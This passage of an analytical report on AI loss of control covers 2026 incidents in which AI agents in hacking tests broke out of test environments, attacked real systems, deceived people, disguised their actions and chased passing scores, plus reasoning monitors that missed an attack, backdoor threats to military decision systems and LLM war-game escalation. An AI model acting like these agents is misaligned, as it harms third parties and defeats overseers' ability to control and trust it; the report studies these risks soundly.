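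Flawed tasks raised both numbers. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and some Claude agents had trouble reaching their intended target. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that agents often look for other routes when they cannot complete a task. Hacking tests also reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and developers run them thousands of times. An agent that schedules tugs will rarely face all these conditions together. However, AISI adds that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions to solve the challenge as intended.

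Both organisations had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so neither rate applies to a product that a port could buy. Anthropic later tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had first reported. The filters on one released model would have blocked all three, and another safeguard, for coding agents, would have blocked two.

Even the same model can misbehave at very different rates in different tests. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, which had no solution inside the rules, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, nearly four times its rate in AISI's testing. Mills reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs where that was the only way to solve the task. A harbour master cannot use any of these figures to estimate how often her own agents will overstep.

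### A broken test or a reckless agent

Many people read the incidents as testing accidents. Constantin argues that one misconfigured test environment is "a story about supplier management", not one about four developers losing control of four models. Andrew Soltan, an Oxford researcher quoted by Xinhua, makes a similar point about the safeguards, which the testers had deliberately turned off. In its July report, Anthropic also considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

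Some critics suspect self-promotion too. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warned that an announcement of this kind also advertises the model's power, and advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until someone corroborated it. METR's review has since corroborated the main events, and it describes behaviour that few companies would choose to advertise. Commercial motives may still affect which incidents companies publicise and how they describe them.

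A testing error gave most of the Claude models the chance to do harm, but it does not explain why they took it, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its initial interpretation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record of its attack and changed the evidence it saw. When there were clearer signs that its targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise the systems as real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

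The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The unreleased model had at first stopped by itself, and in July Anthropic took this as a cautiously hopeful sign. But the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original result may have been luck. This is also a reason to be cautious about Google's verdict on Gemini, which resembles the one Anthropic withdrew.

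Testing error explains the other two cases less well. AISI intended its agents to have internet access, and OpenAI's agents broke through controls that were meant to isolate them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The evidence best supports the view that current models sometimes exceed a task's limits in trying to complete it, especially when the task is very hard or impossible. In every case investigators have described in detail, the agents were trying to complete their exercise or make it look complete. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and METR traced the Hugging Face attack to the agents' pursuit of a passing score. None of the agents appears to have pursued survival or power for its own sake.

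One experiment points to cheating in training as a likely cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tried to get around monitoring. The same model misbehaved less without this training. Developers try to keep such exercises out of ordinary training, but they don't always succeed. When Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises in April, it flagged problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause, and it could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

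Biased reasoning also weakens oversight. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after it has acted. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning persistently described everything as simulated, which led them to treat it as simulated too. But monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

### How serious a warning

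Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR reviewers, told Axios that developers who only strengthen their test environments are fighting a "losing battle", since the agents will be much more capable in six months and will look harder for gaps if they still have the same motives. In a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the reviewers calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

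Some evidence suggests that newer models misbehave less. In Anthropic's simulated attack, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with 80% for the older Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict their behaviour on real systems. Even if the improvement is real, growing use could outweigh it. If companies ran ten times as many agents and each misbehaved three-eighths as often, the number of incidents would still nearly quadruple. More capable agents might also succeed where the agents at AISI failed.

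The Institute for Security and Technology had published a scale for this kind of judgment in February. It looks for seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Level 0 means normal operation with none of these. Five warning levels follow:

- *Level 1:* the indicators appear only in research or controlled tests.
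- *Level 2:* isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- *Level 3:* several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern across deployments.
- *Level 4:* incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, and there is strategic concealment and measurable harm.
- *Level 5:* control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and people have few ways to contain large-scale harm.

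On 6 August, IST rated the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2. It reasoned that the agents' actions had reached real systems and that all the cases involved acquiring resources without authorisation. It considered the AISI case the most worrying because it combined several indicators.

Level 2 is a reasonable rating, but it depends on how one reads the scale. One could argue for Level 1 because the agents were all in tests. If any one mark of Level 4 is enough, the AISI case could be placed there, since IST itself identified resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in it, and the agent tried to disguise what it had done. The case falls short if Level 4 requires all of its marks, because AISI found no real harm. IST's rating also predates METR's review, Google's disclosure and the September reports of harm to ChatGPT users. None of the known damage comes close to the $1.4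 billion at which Stix and colleagues would call a loss of control "bounded".

### What earlier experiments had established

Controlled experiments should be able to show what single incidents can't, such as whether a behaviour recurs and what causes it. In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to an active loss of control. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

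Uuk and colleagues classify a study as "speculative" if it has an insufficient rating on any of the three criteria. If its ratings mostly call for caution, the property is "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the results. "Highly plausible" and "highly implausible" require mostly reasonable ratings. The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. A study in which a model deceived its testers in nine runs out of ten could still make the property only "weakly plausible" if the setting was artificial enough.

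Uuk and colleagues rate six of the eight properties weakly plausible: agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Strategic deception has the broadest support, with seven assessments. They rate autonomous replication speculative because the two available studies conflict. They rate situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, weakly implausible, although more generous scoring could reverse that. Overall, they rate loss of control weakly plausible.

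The verdict concerns models available up to mid-2025, about a year older than those in the summer's incidents. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which may have favoured striking results and made the evidence look stronger than it is. Even so, the verdict was only "weakly plausible". It does not cover passive loss of control, in which people hand over too many decisions.

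The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The incidents partly fill that gap. AISI's agent tried to deceive real people without being told to, and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company for the sake of a score. These cases strengthen the evidence for deception and reward hacking in 2026 models. They are weaker evidence about causes, because nobody set up the conditions to isolate them, and they add little support for autonomous replication or self-preservation. The Claude cases are somewhat consistent with the doubtful verdict on situational awareness, since two of the models misjudged whether their targets were real.

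## Military command and stability between states

Two of the Claude models in the 2026 hacking tests misjudged whether the computers they attacked were real. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude in the war against Iran that same year. It did so through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform. If a model misreads its situation in a war, people may die, and another state may have to work out quickly whether anyone ordered what happened.

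### Meaningful human control

Many governments want people to stay in control of weapons, but they word the requirement differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares their wording. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for appropriate judgment and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states told a group of government experts on autonomous weapons that they wanted "meaningful human control". None of these phrases specifies whether a person has to approve every shot, every mission or only the design of the weapon.

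The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the best-known definition of meaningful human control in 2018. It has two conditions:

- *Tracking:* the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander wants to hit a building because it holds rockets, the system should drop the building from its list once the rockets have gone.
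- *Tracing:* at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and others can rightly hold that person answerable for its effects.

A commander can have meaningful control of a weapon without approving each shot. Some warships carry guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would react too slowly. The captain has meaningful control of such a gun if she understands it and switches it on only where anything moving at a missile's speed must be a missile. An officer who presses the button for every shot can still have very little control.

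If a system proposes 60 targets an hour and a commander needs 20 minutes to check each one properly, he can check three an hour and must approve the other 57 on trust. Over a ten-hour shift, he receives 600 proposals and checks 30. If 2% of the proposals are civilian buildings, there will be 12 in the full set, and his checks will find fewer than one on average. If he approved only the 30 he checked, he would probably hit no civilian buildings, but his army would get a twentieth of the strikes it expected.

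If he signs everything, the tracking condition fails, because his reasons for sparing a clinic never affect what happens to it. The tracing condition is also in doubt, even though his name is on every order, because he couldn't have known which 12 were wrong and his superiors chose the pace. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system he barely controlled.

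The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says an operator who has to approve a thousand targets a day is rubber-stamping them. It contrasts this operator with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack in 1983. Petrov knew his warning system was new and untested, and he had only one alarm to assess and some time to doubt it. An officer today might face dozens of alarms at once, each marked as highly certain.

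Petrov was short of time because missiles fly fast and an army can't slow them down. A commander with a long target list is usually short of time because his own side has decided to strike quickly. That decision can have good military reasons, such as surprise, but the army can reverse it.

Two main proposals address the fast cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that Congress should set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill. It points out that automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests, is strongest in the conditions where armies most want automation. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, has published the opposite advice, that operators should stop second-guessing single targets under fire and watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in what it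 attacks.

People could do what the second proposal asks, and it would probably catch a system that had begun to treat every lorry as a rocket launcher. But if one target in a thousand is a school and the rest are correct, the error rate is only 0.1%, and someone watching for patterns would not notice the mistake before the missile landed. A legal minimum has a different weakness, because the commander with 60 target proposals an hour might meet it just by signing. It would have to specify the time or evidence required for each target to change anything.

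### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, as O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A single officer approving the first 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each. This figure illustrates the pace, not the actual time spent on each target, because Central Command had many officers and had presumably prepared part of the list beforehand.

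On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by late November. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the inquiry. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's account under a headline that overstates it. The officials named four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

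Maven's role in the strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported that the system recommended the school site as a target. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility for the strike.

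Petraeus may well be right that a human made the final decision, but that doesn't establish meaningful human control. If the pictures were too old to show a school, neither Maven nor an officer looking at the same pictures could have taken the school into account, though an officer with a few hours could have asked for a newer picture. Erfan writes that the AI system was doing work that used to take human analysts hours, and the staff cuts had weakened the office that protects civilians. On this account, the error began in the data, and automation removed the time in which somebody might have found it. As for tracing, nine months after the strike no one has publicly answered for it.

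Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The verification system could catch another such error if it compares each target with fresh images and school registers, but it will tend to make the same mistakes as the first system if both rely on the same files.

Such systems can fail through sabotage as well as through accidents like stale data. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how an enemy could corrupt the data a model learns from, feed the model false sensor readings, or tamper with it so that it behaves well in tests and later acts against friendly forces. An officer who has come to trust the system after months of good advice would find it hard to notice.

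Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Central Command had far more control over its target list than over the war. Former officials thought Maven had largely worked as programmed, but Iran was still fighting in November.

### Orders that nobody can refuse

A soldier given a target can refuse to fire, or at least ask for it to be checked again. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) examines what happens to an army when machines replace the people who could do so.

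An army turns a broad order into many narrow ones. "Take the island" becomes a course for each ship and a target for each gun. This works only if people lower down mostly obey, but they keep a little independence. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. As a result, they may not all carry out a corrupt or deranged order from the top.

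Automation has already begun to remove this independence. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a few drones in place of human wingmen. At the next level, a lead drone receives a goal, such as suppressing air defences in a sector, and divides the work among the swarm by itself. In principle, armies could keep automating levels of command until one person commanded a fully automatic force. Anyone who took over that person's position, or deceived them, would control the whole force.

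A coup that needs more people to cooperate is more likely to meet a refusal. Suppose a general needs 1,000 officers to go along, and each would do so with a probability of 99%. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about one in 23,000. If the general needs only five machines, each equally compliant, the chance is about 95%. This calculation overstates the protection that human armies provide, because soldiers influence one another and a coup can survive a few refusals. Many armies have also carried out atrocities with hardly any refusals. Even so, replacing people with machines leaves fewer chances for someone to refuse.

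Torges identifies three possible sources of harm: an outside enemy who hacks a command node, an insider who uses one to stage a coup, and an AI system that makes serious errors or pursues its own goals. He expects armies to build automated forces anyway, because machines don't tire or freeze in battle and because a state whose rival automates may feel obliged to do the same.

Nuclear forces have long given a few people overwhelming power, and Torges borrows three safeguards from them. One of these, *integrity of command*, means the force acts only on genuine orders. In a typical scheme, a commander's device signs each order with a secret key, and each drone checks the signature with a matching public key that cannot produce signatures. A forged or altered order fails the check. But the signature proves only where an order came from, so if an AI system in the middle of the chain of command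 holds a key and starts issuing absurd orders, they will all pass.

*Containment* limits how much of the force any one node can reach. An army with 1,000 drones could split them into ten groups with separate commanders and keys, so that an intruder who took over one commander would get only 100 drones. That protection disappears if all ten groups run the same model and the intruder has found a flaw in it, so Torges also wants to avoid shared weaknesses. Separate groups are harder to mass against one target, and massing them is much of the reason for connecting them.

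*Soundness of command* deals with orders that are genuine but should never have been given. One method requires two people to agree before the force acts. If each has a 1% chance of giving a disastrous order, and they judge independently, there is a 0.01% chance that both will. But two people are harder to reach than one. If each is unavailable 5% of the time, the force cannot act 9.75% of the time, which is a drawback for a state that expects a surprise attack. The other method lets the machines refuse orders on narrow grounds, such as illegality.

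Commanders have good reason to want the first two safeguards, because both stop other people from taking their forces away. Soundness of command restricts the commander himself and usually requires his consent. Nuclear states haven't fully solved the problem of restricting the commander either. American missile crews work in pairs, but the president alone has the authority to order a launch.

Machines that can refuse orders also create problems that a second officer does not. A drone told to reject unlawful targets would probably have accepted the school in Minab if it had relied on the same outdated images. Someone must also decide what counts as unlawful and train the system accordingly, which would give the developer part of the commander's power. An enemy who learned which features trigger a refusal could paint them on its tanks to prevent attacks. Requiring a second human signature seems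 a better first step, at least for orders that commit a large share of the force and can wait a few minutes.

### Language models in simulated crises

If leaders delegate decisions to AI systems or take advice from them in a crisis, it matters whether those systems tend to escalate. Researchers have tested this by having language models play war games.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and could send private messages. The games began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and each of five models was tested ten times in each situation. The researchers scored every action for escalation, giving −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for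 nuclear use.

All five models escalated, even from the neutral start, and their escalation was hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The base version of GPT-4, which had not been fine-tuned, was the most erratic. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." No ministry would deploy such a model, and all five are now long out of date.

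Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar experiment with newer models in early 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, although some reduced the violence.

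Twenty games out of 21 is a striking result, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to almost 100%. The games were also less independent than that calculation assumes, because the same three models played all of them. The difference between conditions may be more useful. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when a deadline approached. A ministry that had tested it only in open-ended games would have bought it in the mistaken belief that it was cautious.

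These war games cannot show how likely a real government is to start a nuclear war on an AI system's advice. No one dies as a result of a model's choices in a game, and its training data includes a great deal of fiction and strategic theory in which crises end badly. A single model plays a whole government, while a real leader hears from officers, lawyers and diplomats who disagree with one another. The designers also chose the available actions, and a player given a short list that includes nuclear strikes may consider them more seriously than an adviser who would have to raise the idea himself. Unless people play the same games under the same rules, nobody can say whether the models were more aggressive than humans would have been.

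The models may also behave better or worse in real use than in a war game. Anthropic's simulated intrusions had a similar problem, since the newer Claude models did harm only after correctly stating that the scenario was not real. War games are therefore more useful for comparing models, and for finding conditions such as deadlines that change their behavior, than for estimating risk.

### Other states' accidents

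A government that kept every model out of its own command system would still be exposed to its rivals' models. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, made this argument in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). The American military pursues superior technology mainly to deter attacks, but deterrence only influences decisions to attack, so it doesn't prevent accidents. New technology also spreads, and the states that copy it may have lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. Released pathogens, computer viruses and AI systems cross borders, so accidents in other countries can affect the United States. Danzig concludes that superiority is more likely to increase the risk of accidents than to reduce it.

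In a hypothetical example, the leading state has a 1% chance each year of an accident that harms others, and each of five followers has a 3% chance. The chance of at least one accident in ten years is then about 80%. If the leader made its own systems perfectly safe, the chance would fall only to 78%. If each follower cut its risk to 1% instead, the chance would fall to about 45%, even with no improvement by the leader. On these assumptions, the leader would reduce the risk far more by helping its rivals with safety than by perfecting its own.

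The most demanding part of Danzig's advice is that the United States should work with its opponents on agreed reporting systems, shared controls and common plans for emergencies. He also wants the military to plan for its own accidents and design systems that recover well. He calls the benefit of keeping "humans in the loop" small and declining, and the Iran war has supported this view more than any of his others.

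He leaves one difficulty in his argument unresolved. Help with safety often makes a system more useful, so a general will hesitate to make an enemy's drones more dependable. Reporting is easier to share than engineering because it reveals less, and the talks between Washington and Beijing have begun with reporting.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that rivals can restrain each other by threat rather than help. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They call their idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. The argument has five steps:

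1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could overpower its rivals. It might find their nuclear submarines, for example, or build a defence that stops their missiles.
2. A state that built a superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger its rivals too. They therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.
3. They can learn of the project in time.
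4. They can stop it fairly easily, with anything from covert interference in the training to missiles aimed at data centres.
5. Every state knows this, so none dares to make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They call it potentially stable, though it would have to be maintained.

The first two premises are the most persuasive. The second also improves on Danzig by giving a state's enemies a motive to care about its accidents before they happen. But the comparison with nuclear weapons obscures a large difference. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, while here a state must strike first, on suspicion, at a project that has not yet hurt anyone. Strategic stability means that rivals have little reason to strike first or escalate, but this kind of deterrence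 depends on their having a reason to do so.

Detection is the weakest premise. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the building looks the same whether its chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers. Let one large project in 50 be truly dangerous, and let a spy agency recognise 90% of the dangerous ones while raising a false alarm about 5% of the others. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the project is dangerous is

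0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

Almost three-quarters of the attacks would therefore hit harmless projects. Attacking could still be rational for a state if the probability of danger times the loss it fears exceeds the loss it expects from attacking. If it puts the feared loss at 100 and the loss from attacking at 20, attacking is rational at any probability of danger above 20%. A state that fears superintelligence more will act on weaker evidence.

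The threshold is just as hard to settle. A nuclear test is a single event, but AI capabilities improve in small steps, none of which turns an ordinary model into a bid for dominance. If the two sides set the threshold in different places, one may cross the other's without knowing it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds, signalling intent and monitoring rival projects among the hard problems that technical work alone will not solve. They propose more openness about data centres and clearly communicated escalation ladders, meaning a shared understanding of which response follows which step.

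Threats of covert sabotage are also hard to use as a deterrent. The rival must believe the threat, but a state that proved it had access to the rival's computers would lose that access. Open threats to bomb data centres are more credible but much more dangerous, because an attack on a nuclear power's soil could start the war that the policy is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues propose placing data centres far from cities, which would save lives but might make an attack more tempting. Even a successful attack may only delay a developer that has kept copies of the weights elsewhere.

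The scheme would also make accidental malfunctions harder to tolerate. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and a state that expects sabotage may suspect it in every failure. The proposal explains quite well why states might attack each other's AI projects, but it gives much less reason to expect that every state would be deterred or that the attacks would stop after the first one.

### Attacks without a human author

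The analysis so far assumes that a state knows who attacked it. Security researchers are now preparing for highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, systems that could plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human direction. None is known to exist yet. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which people chose about 30 targets and AI agents did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Fully autonomous attackers might have arrived between 2028 and 2030 if agents' skill at long tasks had kept doubling every seven or eight months, but METR has since measured a much faster pace in software work.

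Investigators usually trace a cyberattack in three stages, from machines to the people who ran them and from those people to a government. An autonomous agent can break the chain in the middle. It might rent or steal its computers and write its own programs, leaving no working hours, language habits or old tools that point to a particular team. The same traces would then fit several stories:

- A government ordered the attack.
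- A government launched the agent for something smaller, and it went beyond its instructions.
- Criminals or another state copied the agent and used it.
- The agent has no operator any more.

To respond sensibly, a victim has to know which of these is true. Retaliation might make sense in the first case. In the second, the victim needs the other government's help to stop the agent, and bombing that government's command posts would make this harder. In the last, there is nobody for retaliation to deter.

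After Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems in the summer, four days passed before OpenAI told it where the intruders had probably come from. The delay did little harm because the victim was a company and the culprit was willing to admit responsibility. Two nuclear powers might have much less time. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders have only minutes if they want to launch before incoming missiles land, though in other cases they may have days or weeks.

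Nuclear command systems pose a special danger because they share some satellites, cables and power supplies with ordinary forces. An AI agent sent to disrupt conventional communications could damage a nuclear warning system by mistake. The other side might then see the damage as the start of a nuclear attack. Malicious programs have spread further than their makers expected. In 1988, for example, the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet within a day.

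A truthful denial may do little to reassure the victim of an attack by an AI agent, because a guilty government would probably deny intent too. Suppose the victim thinks the attack is equally likely to have been deliberate or accidental, and the suspected government calls to say it was an accident. An innocent government would say this 95% of the time, but a guilty one might say it 80% of the time, so the call lowers the probability of a deliberate attack only from 50% to 46%. If the caller also hands over the means to shut the agent down, which a guilty government would do perhaps 10% of the time, the probability falls to under 10%. A useful warning channel therefore has to provide technical help as well as assurances, and both sides have to decide in advance what they are willing to hand over.

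### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The clearest and oldest agreement dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) discusses this agreement alongside later steps. After Xi met Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026, China stated in its account of the meeting that "AI must be kept under human control". In its own account, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting incidents.

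The 2024 sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warnings, assessments and options that reach the person who decides. A president who had ten minutes to decide and an AI system's summary to read would comply with the agreement but be in much the same position as the commander with 60 targets an hour. This gap matters because both countries appear to be integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to the researcher Lora Saalman.

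On 20 November, after a further meeting in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports this as a broad rule. Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) has a longer, narrower quotation, in which Bessent said that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Neither version defines "major", and a cyberattack that seems minor to the side launching it may seem major to its victim.

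The warning channel is also still vague. Before the meeting, Bessent said the two countries would share testing methods and set up direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. At the summit, Trump spoke against global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for coordination on safety.

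Lonergan classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and aim to prevent misunderstandings. They include no verification or enforcement and don't limit what either side can build, which may be why they were possible. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than most other questions about either. Stokes (2025) proposes extending the 2024 pledge to the other nuclear powers, and notes that Britain and France have made similar statements. He also wants governments to work out how to verify the pledge, which will be hard because inspectors can't tell from a missile who will decide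 to fire it.

The most specific proposals for the United States and China come from two scholars in *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai would forbid AI to decide whether to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems by itself, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also asks for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries can't use the same words for different amounts of autonomy. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for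 AI risks* (2026) described them in September.

Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive system might respond automatically to something suspicious, and the other country might mistake this for an attack and retaliate. Officials could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that Chinese officials would answer. They refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, and she writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days.

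Automated systems could exchange many attacks in that time. Sisson's rule seems more useful than a hotline against such an exchange, because it applies before the first attack and doesn't depend on anyone answering a call. But it would not stop an agent that ignored its instructions, so the two governments would still need the hotline and someone with the authority to answer it.

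## Markets, infrastructure and economic stability

People can lose control of automated systems in an economy quickly or slowly. In a fast failure, the systems do something costly before anyone can step in, so the harm depends largely on how soon someone stops them. Stock exchanges have long had to deal with machines that act faster than people can respond. In slow dependence, the systems may work well for years while businesses lose the ability to manage without them, until switching them off would do more harm than tolerating their faults. Neither case requires an AI system to gain control of anything. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control through disruption alone.

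The two best-documented fast failures happened in 2010 and 2012 and involved much simpler programs than today's agents.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investor decided to protect its shares against a fall in prices by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of big American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

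The program's rule, to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, treated heavy trading as a sign of many willing buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. But as prices fell, fast automated traders began trading the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep them. If this raised the volume to 50,000, the program would sell 4,500.

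FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the figures from the official investigation. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts. The program and other investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 in total, while investors who wanted to hold the contracts bought only about 50,000. Short-term traders were left with the other 30,000. The E-Mini fell 5% in four and a half minutes.

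At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Other selling then eased, buyers returned and the price recovered, even though the program kept selling. It sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, so it must have sold the last 40,000 more than twice as fast as the first 35,000, mostly while the price was rising. The sale alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse, which also required buyers to withdraw. According to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by nearly 1,000 points that afternoon, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value. It regained much of the loss by the close.

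### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator.

Knight's router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. A change in 2005 had disabled the count, and nobody had tested the code afterwards. When the market opened on 1 August, some orders meant for the new code set off the old code,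 which kept trading after the orders were complete.

Knight Capital's order router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

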